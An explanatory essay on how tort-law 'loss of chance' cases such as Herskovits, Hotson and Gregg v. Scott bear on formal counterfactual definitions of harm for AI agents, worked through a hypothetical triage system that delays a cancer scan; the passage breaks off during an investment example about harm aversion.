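# Harm from AI Decisions as a Lost Chance: What Tort Law Can Teach Formal Definitions of Harm

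## Why a lowered chance is hard to count as harm

A decision can lower a person's chance of a good outcome even though nobody can show that it changed the outcome. Lawyers call this the problem of loss of chance. It arises in tort law, the rules under which people can claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's wrongful conduct. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) traces the problem, as is usual, to *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English case about a beauty-contest semi-finalist who did not hear in time that she could compete for one of twelve prizes. Most of the later cases are medical. Since 2022, researchers have tried to define harm mathematically so that AI systems can avoid it, and they have run into the same problem.

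Suppose a hospital uses a triage system that reads referrals and decides who gets a scan first. It wrongly puts a man with a persistent cough in the routine queue. His scan comes six months late and shows lung cancer. With a prompt scan he would have had a 39% chance of survival, but after the late one he has 25%. He dies, and nobody can tell whether prompt care would have saved him.

The percentages come from *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983), a Supreme Court of Washington case about a human mistake. Leslie Herskovits saw a doctor about a cough in December 1974 and went home with cough medicine. A doctor outside the cooperative suspected cancer, a procedure in June 1975 confirmed it, and Herskovits died in March 1977, aged 60. The outside doctor testified that 39% of patients with a stage 1 tumour live five years, against 25% at stage 2. He could not say which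 stage the tumour had reached in December 1974, so a loss of 14 percentage points was the most his evidence could support. One of the cooperative's own doctors thought an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference. For the appeal, both sides agreed to assume the 14-point loss. The triage case treats both figures as exact, although few real claimants have exact figures.

### What the family has to prove

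The man's family would probably sue in negligence, the tort of injuring someone through carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main legal basis for governing the newest AI systems too. American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits over these systems.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that a claimant must ordinarily prove:

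- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some standard of care. Doctors owe their patients the standard that prevails in the medical community; assume that the hospital owes the same when it hands the sorting of referrals to software.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that standard. Assume that the wrongly delayed scan did.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises. Death is one.
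- **Causation.** The breach caused the injury.

Causation has two parts, proximate cause and but-for causation. Proximate cause limits liability to results that follow directly enough from the breach, typically those the defendant could have foreseen. An untreated cancer after a missed scan easily meets this requirement. The second part is but-for causation, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The US Supreme Court called this requirement "textbook tort law" in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*, a 2020 discrimination case (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024). The Court also used a term familiar to statisticians, writing that the statute "directs our attention to the counterfactual", which in that case meant what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white.

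Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the law sets a standard of proof for how sure a court must be. Civil cases use the preponderance standard, which English courts call the balance of probabilities. A claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, meaning its probability is above 50%. In Washington, a medical expert's testimony that an act "might have" or "possibly did" cause the injury was not enough to get a case to a jury, because the expert had to be able to say that it "probably" did.

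In the triage case, the family must show that the man would probably have lived if the scan had been prompt. They cannot, because his chance of living with a prompt scan was only 39%. The trial judge dismissed the claim of Herskovits's widow on this ground before any jury heard it. The Supreme Court of Washington revived the claim, though its judges disagreed about whether Herskovits's injury was the death or the lost chance. Under the ordinary rule, the size of the drop from 39% does not matter, and the family in the triage case would get nothing even if the error had reduced the man's chance to zero.

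### The chance before and the cause after

Symbols help here because percentages of percentages are confusing. The lead opinion in *Herskovits* describes the same fall in the chance of survival, from 39% to 25%, as a 14 percent reduction in one place and a 36 percent reduction in another. Both figures are correct, because the fall is 14 percentage points, which is 36% of the original 39.

The baseline is the conduct against which one measures the actual decision, here a prompt scan. Write p0 for the chance of the good outcome under the baseline and p1 for the chance under the actual decision. The lost chance is p0 − p1. Turned round into risks of death, the background risk is B = 1 − p0 and the total risk is C = 1 − p1. For the man in the routine queue:

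- p0 = 0.39 and p1 = 0.25, so the lost chance is 0.14
- B = 0.61 and C = 0.75, so the added risk C − B is also 0.14

These four numbers describe his prospects at the time of the decision, whereas death either happens or does not. Once he has died, the probability that the delay caused his death, given that both occurred, must be worked out separately, and it is neither 39% nor 14%.

Of a hundred patients like him, all with the same late scan, 75 would die. Sixty-one of those would have died even after a prompt scan, so the delay killed the other 14, assuming it helped no one. At trial everyone knows that the man is among the 75, so Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, excludes the 25 survivors and puts the probability that the delay caused his death at 14/75, or about 19%. The family's case is weaker than the 39% suggested, because the death is itself some evidence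 that prompt care would not have cured his tumour.

Pressman describes what happened in two ways. The man certainly suffered a "caused loss of chance", of 14 points, and his family has a "chance of caused loss", of 19%. Confusing the two can change who wins. In *Renzi v. Paredes*, a Massachusetts case of 2008, negligence raised the risk of harm from 42% to 70%. Of every 70 patients who come to harm under those figures, 42 would have done so anyway. The chance that the negligence made the difference is therefore 28/70, or 40%, and the claim fails the ordinary test. Someone who looked only at the patient's chance of escaping harm before the negligence, which was better than even, could wrongly conclude that the doctor probably caused the harm.

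The fraction (C − B)/C exceeds one half only when C is more than twice B, so the negligence has to more than double the risk. With a background risk of 61%, the total risk would have to pass 122%, which is impossible however gross the error. The Supreme Court of Washington saw the ordinary rule as a "blanket release from liability" for anyone who treats patients with less than an even chance, and Simons writes of a "pocket of legal immunity" in a recurring class of cases. This immunity is easier to see with software. If a triage system repeats one mistake with a hundred such patients, it kills 14 of them, and none of the 75 bereaved families can prove its case.

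The rule still has some merit. In any one of those 75 cases, a court that held the hospital liable for the death would more likely than not be making it pay for a death it did not cause.

### People like him, and him

The count of 14 assumed that the delay helped no patient. Much of the argument about AI and harm depends on a distinction that appears when we drop this assumption.

An interventional probability describes what happens to people of a given kind if someone acts in a certain way. In principle, an experiment could measure it by giving half of a large group of similar patients a prompt scan and the other half a late one, then counting the survivors in each half, though no ethics board would allow this. Both p0 and p1 are interventional. A counterfactual probability describes what would have happened to a particular person had someone acted differently. No experiment can measure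 that directly, because each patient gets only one of the two scans. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a trial determines how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not how each patient's outcome under one treatment relates to the same patient's outcome under the other.

The open part matters. In one imaginary population of a hundred patients, the delay never helps. In another, it saves six people, say because early surgery would have killed them.

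| | Delay never helps | Delay helps six |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 25 | 19 |
| Die either way | 61 | 55 |
| Live only with a prompt scan | 14 | 20 |
| Live only with a late scan | 0 | 6 |
| Survivors if all scans are prompt | 39 | 39 |
| Survivors if all scans are late | 25 | 25 |
| Deaths after a late scan that the delay caused | 14 of 75 (19%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |

A trial of any size would yield 39% and 25% in both populations, so it could not distinguish between them. Yet the probability that the delay killed this man, which is what the family asked about, is 19% in one population and 27% in the other.

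A single answer requires an added model of how outcomes come about. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes every outcome given some unobserved background factors. The triage case needs only one equation: survival = f(scan, E), where E stands for everything about the man that nobody recorded, such as how fast the tumour grew or how strong his heart was. The function f is deterministic, so E and the timing of the scan together determine whether the man lives, and probability comes in only because nobody knows E.

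With such a model, one can compute what would have happened if the scan had been prompt. One takes all the possible values of E, keeps those that fit the facts (a late scan and a death), then replaces "late scan" with "prompt scan", leaving E unchanged, and finds the share of the remaining cases in which the man lives. In the table, the first four rows stand in for E. Seventy-five patients fit the facts, and a prompt scan would save 14 of them in one population and 20 in the other. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this share by its standard name, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the bad outcome would not have happened without the decision, given that both occurred, and so it puts a number on the but-for test. They also accept that data alone cannot determine this number. It depends on the model, and the calculation will not reveal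 whether someone has picked the wrong column of the table.

### Why designers of AI agents want a definition

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its designers commonly give it a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and have it choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average weighted by each outcome's probability. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the man with the cough has an expected utility of 0.39 with a prompt scan and 0.25 with a late one. An agent that maximised his expected utility would have scanned him promptly without needing a definition of harm.

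Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80 patients in a hundred recover and 20 die, so an agent that compares only expected results has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the 20 who die after the milder treatment would all have died without it, so the treatment only failed to help them. Of the 20 who die after the harsher one, ten would have lived without it. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour the milder treatment. An agent that maximises expected utility is "indifferent to harm", since it will accept any amount of extra harm to some people in return for an equal benefit to others.

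More recent papers take a similar approach. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the proportion of people who end up worse off under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm an AI system expects from a decision by comparing that decision with a default the system could have chosen instead.

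Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether the difference between the two treatments should count as harm. They point out that a doctor who picks one of two accepted treatments with equal average results has met the standard of due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They set out an alternative called interventionist harm, which means choosing an option whose expected result is worse than the other option's for people with the same known features. Experiments can measure this difference. By this measure, neither treatment is harmful, but the triage delay clearly is, because it lowers the patient's chance from 39% to 25%.

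Courts sit awkwardly between these positions. The but-for test is a counterfactual question about one patient, but the evidence that reaches a judge is usually interventional at best, a pair of survival rates for patients of that type. Judges have had to decide cases despite that gap for more than a century, so tort law might help designers of AI agents define harm in two ways. It might supply reasons for choices that the mathematics leaves open, such as what to compare a decision with and whether one person's gain may offset another's loss. Richens and colleagues already draw on it a little when they suggest standard clinical practice as the natural comparison for a negligent medical decision. Tort law might also provide cases that show a definition needs correcting, because no court could defend the formula's answer to the people in front of it. Courts might need help from formal work too,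 since Simons maintains that most American courts that put a price on a lost chance calculate it incorrectly.

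## Deciding whether the injury is the bad outcome or the lost chance

A court that wants to award some damages to the family of the man in the routine queue can get around the 50% threshold in two ways. It can treat the lost chance of survival as the injury. The hospital's error lowered the man's chance by 14 percentage points, and the family can prove that loss under the ordinary preponderance standard, because a six-month delay very probably did lower his chance. Alternatively, the court can keep the death as the injury and relax the proof of causation, so that a 19% probability that the delay killed him is enough for partial damages.

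In Pressman's terms, redefining the injury compensates a caused loss of chance, while relaxing causation compensates a chance of caused loss. The two approaches award somewhat different sums, but they differ more if the man survives. His chance of survival still fell from 39% to 25%, so he seems to have a claim if the injury is the lost chance, but he has none if the injury is death.

### A contest place and a broken hip

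*Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a breach of contract, not a tort. Seymour Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, advertised a contest in which newspaper readers would vote for the entrants and he would choose the winners from those with the most votes. Some 6,000 people applied, according to a later legal commentary, *Chaplin v Hicks* (2021). According to a case summary, also headed *Chaplin v Hicks*, fifty women reached the interviews, twelve would get acting engagements, and a jury awarded Miss Chaplin £100 because her invitation came too late.

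On those numbers her chance was about 24%, so she could not have shown that she would probably have won. The court upheld the award anyway. Her contract gave her a right to belong to "a limited class of competitors", and the breach had deprived her of any chance of a prize. The loss could still be valued even though the result depended on someone else's choice. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought £100 was too much based on averages alone, though the jury had seen her and could consider that she had come first in her own district.

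English courts later did the same for clients whose solicitors missed a deadline for suing and for a worker whose former employer wrote a careless reference. Medical patients have had less success. Stephen Hotson, aged 13, fell out of a tree and broke his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and the joint lost its blood supply and never recovered. The trial judge thought the fall had probably ruptured too many blood vessels for the joint to be saved, but he saw a 25% chance that enough had survived. He therefore awarded a quarter of full damages, £11,500.

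In 1987 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously overturned the award. Lord Hoffmann later explained why in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). English courts estimate the chance of future events in percentages, but they decide past facts on the balance of probabilities and then treat the more probable answer as certain. The number of blood vessels that had survived the fall was a past fact. There were probably too few for the boy to recover, so the court treated that as certain and concluded that he had no chance of recovery for the hospital to destroy.

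This result depended more on a rule of proof than on what anyone knew about the hip. The hospital had failed to examine Hotson properly, so nobody had checked the blood vessels. Baroness Hale, another judge in *Gregg*, compared his case to a coin that had already landed before he arrived, "or at least the claimant could not prove otherwise". She added that in many other cases the coin is still in the air when the doctor makes the mistake.

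### Joseph King's proposal

The Washington judges who revived the claim of Leslie Herskovits's widow in 1983 disagreed about what the injury was. The lead opinion, by Justice Dore, kept the death as the injury and held that a fall in his chance of survival from 39% to 25% was enough evidence of causation for a jury to consider. A concurring opinion redefined the injury as the lost chance, following a 1981 *Yale Law Journal* article by the law professor Joseph King. Simons writes that the concurrence and the article have had an "enormous impact" on later cases.

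King imagined a patient who has a heart attack and would have a 40% chance of surviving it with proper care, but whose doctor negligently destroys that chance. King argued that a court should compensate for the lost chance itself, at 40% of what the patient's life would have been worth had he survived. He rejected asking whether the doctor probably killed the patient, since the answer is bound to be no. He applied the same reasoning to patients with good prospects, arguing that a court should award 95% of full damages for the loss of a 95% chance. Courts have adopted the part of the proposal that helps patients with poor prospects, but Simons reports that no court has officially adopted the other part.

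King's proposal would not necessarily have helped Hotson. Lord Mackay, one of the judges in Hotson's case, concluded that none of the *Herskovits* opinions would have changed the result, because on the facts found at trial the boy had no chance left when he reached the hospital.

The same point could have caused trouble for Herskovits. Nobody knew whether his tumour was still at stage 1 in December 1974, but that was a question of past fact, like the state of the boy's blood vessels. It was also uncertain what would have happened to a patient with a stage 1 tumour, and better evidence about December 1974 would not have settled that. An English court would have decided the stage on the balance of probabilities before it considered any percentages. The Washington judges did not need to decide it, because both sides had agreed to assume the 14-point loss.

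### Whether Malcolm Gregg had a chance to lose

*Gregg v. Scott* raised the question that *Hotson* had left open. In November 1994 Malcolm Gregg showed a doctor a lump under his left arm, and the doctor told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months, during which the cancer spread into his chest. The experts counted a patient as cured after ten years without disease. According to the figures given to the court, 42% of such patients were cured with prompt treatment, and by the time of the trial Gregg's own chance of a cure was 25%. These numbers are very close to those of the man in the routine queue, but Gregg, unlike him, was still alive when the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

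Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought the ordinary rule indefensible. In his view, a patient who loses a 45% chance of recovery has suffered as real a loss as one who loses a 55% chance, and the doctor's duty to the first patient is "hollow" if only the second can sue. He thought it natural to compensate patients for lost prospects because the purpose of the duty is to improve those prospects. He accepted *Hotson* for cases in which the patient's condition at the time of the mistake determines what would have happened. Where doctors could not say what would have happened even with full knowledge of that condition, he would have awarded damages for any significant fall in the patient's prospects.

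One of Lord Nicholls's illustrations is weaker than it looks. He complained that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can obtain compensation, while one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing cannot. But if the first patient fails to recover, the probability that negligence made the difference is only 20/60, or one third, assuming negligence never helps anyone. That patient should therefore also fail the ordinary more-likely-than-not test. The second patient fails with a higher probability, 40%, so the contrast is even starker than Lord Nicholls made it.

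Lord Hope, the other dissenter, relied on the tumour's growth during the delay, which he regarded as a physical injury that Gregg had proved in the ordinary way. Courts already compensate people for risks that follow from a proven injury. If a head injury brings a 20% risk of epilepsy, the award reflects that risk. Lord Hope thought Gregg's reduced prospects could be treated in the same way, as a consequence of the enlarged tumour. Baroness Hale found this argument attractive for a long time but finally rejected it, because Gregg still had to show that the growth during the delay, and not the disease he already had, caused his later suffering.

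Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, denied that Gregg's future had ever been a matter of chance. "Everything has a determinate cause, even if we do not know what it is," he wrote. Something about Gregg's genes, his tumour or his later life would decide whether he survived, even though doctors could not identify it. Courts deal with such gaps in knowledge by making the claimant prove his case, and calling the gap a "lost chance" would let Gregg avoid that burden.

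This is very close to the structural causal model of the triage case, in which the timing of the scan and the unrecorded factors E together determine whether a patient lives. If delay never helps, the late scan kills 14 patients in a hundred and makes no difference to whether the other 86 survive. The 14% is the probability that someone who does not know E should give to a particular patient being among those 14, not a partial loss that every patient suffers.

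If that defeats Gregg's claim, it is not obvious why Miss Chaplin won hers. Lord Hoffmann drew on Helen Reece's article *Losses of Chances in the Law* (1996), which distinguishes natural processes, whose outcomes have fixed causes, from human choices, which the law treats as free. On this account, Miss Chaplin lost a real chance because Hicks could still have chosen her or not, whereas Hotson's and Gregg's outcomes were already fixed, though unknown.

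Lord Hoffmann conceded that the law does not follow this line consistently. If a case depends on what the claimant would have done, for instance whether he would have worn a safety harness, he must prove it on the balance of probabilities, although his choices are as free as anyone else's. He can recover for a lost chance only when the chance depends on what a third party would have done. Lord Hoffmann called this distinction apparently arbitrary and attributed it to policy.

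The distinction is even odder when software makes the choice. Suppose a program with fixed weights had picked the twelve winners. Anyone could have run Miss Chaplin's application through it afterwards to see whether she would have won. By Reece's test, she would not have lost a real chance, because the program's result for her was already fixed, even though nobody had checked it.

Determinism is also not enough to support Lord Hoffmann's conclusion. The result of a lottery scratch card is fixed before the shop sells it, yet someone who burns an unscratched card has plainly deprived its owner of something of value. A Missouri court made a similar point about medicine in *Wollen v. DePaul Health Center* (1992), writing that a cancer patient would pay to choose between three unmarked doors if one of them led to life. What lies behind each door is already fixed, but the choice is still worth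 paying for. People value chances because they do not know the outcome, and it makes little difference whether that outcome is already fixed.

A better argument against Gregg is that a chance of money differs from a chance of avoiding physical harm. Baroness Hale quoted the tort scholar Tony Weir, who accepted that losing a chance of money is like losing money, "just less in quantity", but thought that losing a chance of keeping a leg is nothing like losing the leg. The owner of an unused scratch card can sell it, but nobody can sell a 42% chance of being alive in ten years. That makes the chance of survival hard to price but not worthless, and courts regularly put a figure on lost legs and lost lives.

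### The other reasons for rejecting the claim

Only Lord Hoffmann rested his decision mainly on determinism. Lord Phillips was more troubled by the numbers. The 42% came from a model of a hundred patients with Gregg's type of cancer. The 25% was a prognosis for Gregg himself at the trial, after five years in which he had undergone treatment, relapsed and survived. The gap between the two figures therefore reflected everything that had happened to him, and Lord Phillips thought it was a fallacy to attribute the whole gap to the delay. When counsel asked Gregg's expert directly about the delay, the expert estimated that it had lowered the chance from about 30% to about 10%.

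By the time of the appeal, Gregg had gone another three years without a relapse. Lord Phillips suspected that the delay had made Gregg's cure more painful but had not prevented it. He concluded that this was the wrong case for changing the law, but he left open the possibility of a proportionate award where negligence has raised the chance of a bad outcome and that outcome has happened.

Baroness Hale thought the real problem was how two definitions of injury could coexist. She took the example of a leg worth £100,000. At present, a claimant gets £100,000 if negligence probably caused the loss of the leg, and nothing otherwise. If the injury were the lost chance, a claimant would get £90,000 for losing a 90% chance of keeping the leg and £20,000 for losing a 20% chance. If claimants could choose between the definitions, they would claim for the leg when they could prove causation and for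 the chance when they could not, so defendants would almost always pay something. If they could not choose, most people who now win in full would get less.

She also doubted that claimants would ever have much trouble proving a lost chance. In *Rufo v. Hosking* (2004), an Australian court could not find that a doctor's steroid treatment had caused a patient's spinal fractures, but it did find that too much steroid had deprived her of a chance of less spinal damage. Careful treatment is meant to improve a patient's chances, so careless treatment will nearly always seem to have reduced them. King would have accepted proportionate awards for everyone, which answers the complaint about unfairness to defendants, but the many claimants who now recover in full would receive less.

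### Matsuyama and a theory of injury

Three years after *Gregg*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went the other way on similar facts in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of heartburn and stomach pain to his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, since 1995. Birnbaum knew that Matsuyama's upbringing in Korea and Japan and his smoking raised his risk of stomach cancer, but until May 1999 he did not order the tests that would have found it. The tests revealed a two-centimetre mass, and Matsuyama died that October.

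The jury decided that the cancer had been at stage 2 when the negligence began and that Matsuyama then had a 37.5% chance of survival. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded his family 37.5% of that, or $328,125, plus $160,000 for his pain and suffering. Birnbaum argued on appeal that any such award weakened the standard of proof. The court replied that the doctrine it was adopting redefined the injury and left the rules on causation unchanged. The family still had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that Birnbaum had harmed Matsuyama, but the harm was the reduction in his chance of survival.

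The court expressly rejected the other approach, which an Arizona court had taken in *Thompson v. Sun City Community Hospital* (1984) by letting juries consider causation on weaker evidence than usual. It also answered the complaint that a chance below 50% is speculative. The size of a probability is separate from how confidently an expert can estimate it, so a well-supported 49% is no more speculative than a well-supported 51%. This seems right, and it means that a small chance is not a kind of weak evidence.

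The court is less convincing when it claims that a probability of survival "is part of the patient's condition", as if it were a physical property like the tumour. The plaintiff's expert put five-year survival at stage 2 between 30% and 50%, and the defence expert put it between 25% and 40%. At stage 1 both put it at 60% or more. The tumour was the same whichever stage the jury chose and whichever expert it believed, but the probability varied with the group of patients to whom Matsuyama was compared. A probability can be a sound basis for compensation without being a physical property of the patient, so the court's argument does not need this claim.

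The redefinition also raised a problem under the Massachusetts wrongful death statute, which makes a person liable if his negligence "causes the death" of another. If the injury was not the death, the statute would seem not to apply. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court still held that a claim for a lost chance of survival is close enough to a claim for wrongful death for the statute to apply. Simons regards such reasoning as a fiction and prefers to admit openly that courts are making an exception to the rules on causation.

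There are precedents for an open exception. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The California court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. The injury was plainly the wound, so the court had no need to declare that each hunter had deprived the victim of a chance of avoiding it. Courts in Oklahoma and New Jersey have taken a similar approach to lost medical chances, awarding partial damages without redefining the injury. Simons would limit the exception to mistakes that recur in situations where victims can seldom prove causation, and for which reliable statistics exist. A triage system that repeats one error could meet the first condition more easily than a single doctor, and if it logs every referral, those records would help meet the second.

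### The driver who hits nobody

Simons's main objection to the redefinition is that it would let far too many people claim damages. A man who speeds through a town and hits nobody has still raised the risk of injury for everyone he passed. If a lower chance of staying unhurt is an injury, all of them have suffered one and can easily prove that he caused it. Each could then claim a small share of the damages for a broken leg or a death. The same goes for the target of a gunshot that misses. Tort law might compensate that person for the fright, but it has never added a fraction of the damages for a killing that did not happen.

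Defenders can answer that a doctor's duty is special because people go to a doctor, unlike a driver, to improve their prospects. Lord Nicholls would have limited claims to people who were already ill and whose doctor had a duty to treat that illness, excluding people whom someone had merely exposed to a toxic substance. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also confined its ruling to medical negligence, partly because patients expect their doctors to seek the best outcome and partly because medicine has better data on survival than most fields. Simons doubts that the duty is so unusual. A landlord may have a duty to protect tenants from violent attack, and a tenant whose landlord fails to fix a lock has also lost a chance of safety.

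The appeal to a special duty excludes the pedestrians but not the patient who gets better. The same doctor owed him the same duty, and his chance of survival fell by as much as that of the patient who died. Of a hundred men who had the late scan, 25 survive and 75 die, but each of the hundred lost 14 percentage points.

Most supporters of the redefinition do not want to compensate the 25. King himself, in a second article in 1998, opposed awards to patients who had not yet suffered the final harm. But this restriction undermines his theory. The legal scholar John Makdisi argued that if a patient can claim only after losing the benefit itself, then losing the benefit was the real injury. A court that calls the lost chance the injury but awards damages only after the patient dies differs from one that relaxes causation mainly in how it calculates damages.

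### Claims before the outcome arrives

Few courts that accept loss of chance have had to decide whether a patient can claim while the outcome is still uncertain. Most that have faced the question say no, according to Simons. In *Alberts v. Schultz* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Mexico called the lost chance the injury but stressed that "actual physical harm" must accompany it. The court also distinguished a lost chance from exposure to something that may cause harm later. A handful of courts, including courts in Minnesota and Indiana, have allowed patients to claim for a risk of harm before the harm occurs.

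Simons would treat a patient whom doctors already know to be incurable differently, as someone who has suffered the outcome, with an adjustment for when she is likely to die. These refusals also do not affect people such as the accident victim with a risk of epilepsy, whose future risk is attached to a proven injury. In such cases, English courts can make a provisional award and let the claimant return for further damages if the further illness develops.

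The Louisiana case of *Claudet v. Weyrich* (1995) shows that damages can depend on whether the patient is still alive at trial. A late cancer diagnosis had raised a woman's risk of death from 25% to 58%. She was alive when the court heard her case, and it upheld an award that included 33% of full damages for the added risk. If she had died first, the probability that the delay had killed her would have been 33/58, or 57%. That passes the ordinary more-likely-than-not test, so her family would have been entitled to full damages. By suing early, she secured a partial award but gave up the prospect of a full one.

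A court could postpone every claim until the patient either dies or is safe, but that might take ten years, and a sick person may need the money now. Deciding earlier is also risky, because the patient's chance of survival can change, as it did in *Gregg*. After his relapse in early 1998, Gregg's chance was 10% to 15%. At the trial it was 20% to 30%, and by the appeal the House of Lords had reason to think his prospects were good. A judge valuing his lost chance would have been valuing something different at each of these times.

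Baroness Hale went further and wondered whether the delay had reduced Gregg's chances at all, since he had turned out to be in the lucky minority at every stage. This confuses the risk with the result. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette still had a one-in-six chance of dying. Survival is some evidence that a patient's prospects were better than the doctors thought, but it cannot rule out that a delay worsened them.

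### Whether a risk is itself a harm

A philosophical dispute about whether pure risk is itself a harm underlies the legal one. A pure risk is one that never leads to the bad outcome and that the person never notices. This excludes anxiety, extra treatment and higher insurance premiums, which are real harms but come from knowing about a risk or responding to it. A court can compensate for them separately.

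The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to risk is a harm in its own right. The strongest support for this view is that people pay to avoid risks. A patient would pay more for a doctor who raises his chance of survival from 25% to 39%, and would be foolish not to. It seems strange to hold that a careless doctor who takes away those 14 percentage points has not harmed the patient.

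But the willingness to pay has another explanation. Before the outcome is known, people can buy a better outcome only by paying for a better chance of it. Afterwards, a survivor who learns that a doctor lowered his odds may be angry, but he would have no reason to swap his life for one in which the odds had been better and everything else had gone the same way. The tort scholar Sandy Steel, whom Simons quotes, points out that losing a 20% chance of avoiding a painful injury is nothing like suffering 20% of the pain. The tort theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky likewise maintain that the duty of care is usually a duty not to injure people, not a separate duty to avoid raising their risk.

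Finkelstein's side also has to explain what happens when the risk comes true. If the risk and the death are both harms, a man who dies after a late scan has suffered two, and his family could claim for both. According to Simons, Finkelstein answers that the claim for the risk "merges" into the claim for the injury and disappears. This avoids double counting, but it makes the risk seem more like a forecast of harm than a harm, because it counts only until the outcome is known. Most harms do not vanish when something worse follows from them. A broken leg, for example, remains a harm even if the patient later dies of an infection in it.

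Exposing someone to a risk may still be wrong even if the exposure does not harm him, and people can reasonably want laws against it. Simons suggests that regulation and criminal law are usually better responses to dangerous conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, which is how most countries deal with speeding.

### An AI decision whose outcome is still open

Suppose the man in the routine queue has just had his late scan. Doctors have found the tumour and begun treatment, and nobody knows whether he will live. If the lost chance is the injury, the triage system has already harmed him by 14 points. An auditor could work this out from p0 and p1 alone, without knowing E or waiting for the outcome. The auditor could also use the system's records to count every patient it had wrongly sent to the routine queue, including those who will recover.

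Even if the lost chance is the injury, we still have to decide when it occurred. If a nurse had spotted the error and arranged a scan the next day, the man's chance would still have been about 39%. It fell over six months as the tumour grew. A designer who wants a system to measure lost chances must therefore decide whether to measure them when the system makes its decision, when someone could last have corrected it, or when treatment begins.

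If the injury is the death, the triage system has not yet harmed the man. If he dies, there will be a 19% probability that the system caused his death, and if he lives, it will not have caused that injury. This view fits most people's sense of what happened, but it is little use to a system that must choose a queue before anyone knows the outcome.

Tort law uses the lost chance even when it is not the injury. As Simons notes, how much a precaution would improve someone's prospects helps to decide whether leaving it out was careless. A court judges carelessness by what the defendant could have known at the time. A designer could separate the two tasks in the same way. The system would use the 14 points to decide which queue the man belongs in, and if he died, a court could use the 19% to decide what his family should get.

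## Defining harm so that an AI agent can compute it

To design a triage system that avoids harm, developers need a rule that takes the patient's known features and the available options and returns a number. Researchers have proposed three such rules since 2022. Much as the judges did in *Gregg v. Scott*, the researchers disagree about whether harm depends on what would have happened to this patient or on the prospects of patients like him.

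### What would have happened instead

Richens and colleagues begin with the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Without it" could mean many things, so whoever applies the definition must choose a default action, which serves as the baseline. The harm of an action is then

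h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is what the agent did, x is what it knew about the person, y is the outcome and ā is the default action. The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default could have produced. P is the probability of y′ given everything that actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The "max" turns negative numbers into zero, so a case in which the default would have been worse counts as no harm. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the subtraction reversed.

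In the triage case, let survival count as 1 and death as 0, and let the default be a prompt scan. If the man in the routine queue dies, the harm is the probability that he would have lived with a prompt scan, which is the probability of necessity, 14/75 or about 0.19. If he lives, the harm is zero. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected harm is his 75% chance of dying multiplied by 14/75, or 0.14. The same definition gives both the 19% relevant to a court and the 14 percentage points relevant to the triage system.

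These figures assume monotonicity, meaning that the delay never helps anyone who would have died after a prompt scan. In the other imaginary population, where the delay saves six patients in a hundred, the expected harm is 0.20 and the expected benefit is 0.06. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these numbers:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

The change in expected utility equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. In any single case, at least one of the two is zero, so benefit minus harm equals the actual utility minus the utility under the default. The average of that difference depends only on the two separate averages, not on how the outcomes pair up within individual patients.

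For the late scan, the left side is 0.25 − 0.39, or −0.14, in both populations. The right side is 0 − 0.14 in one and 0.06 − 0.20 in the other. So the lost chance is expected harm minus expected benefit. A clinical trial can measure this difference, but not the expected harm or the expected benefit separately. A court that awards damages for a lost chance has therefore already deducted any good the same mistake might have done.

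### Making an agent averse to harm

An agent that maximises expected utility lets a unit of benefit cancel a unit of harm. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit, so at λ = 1 it requires at least two. At λ = 0 it maximises expected utility as before.

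Their investment example shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

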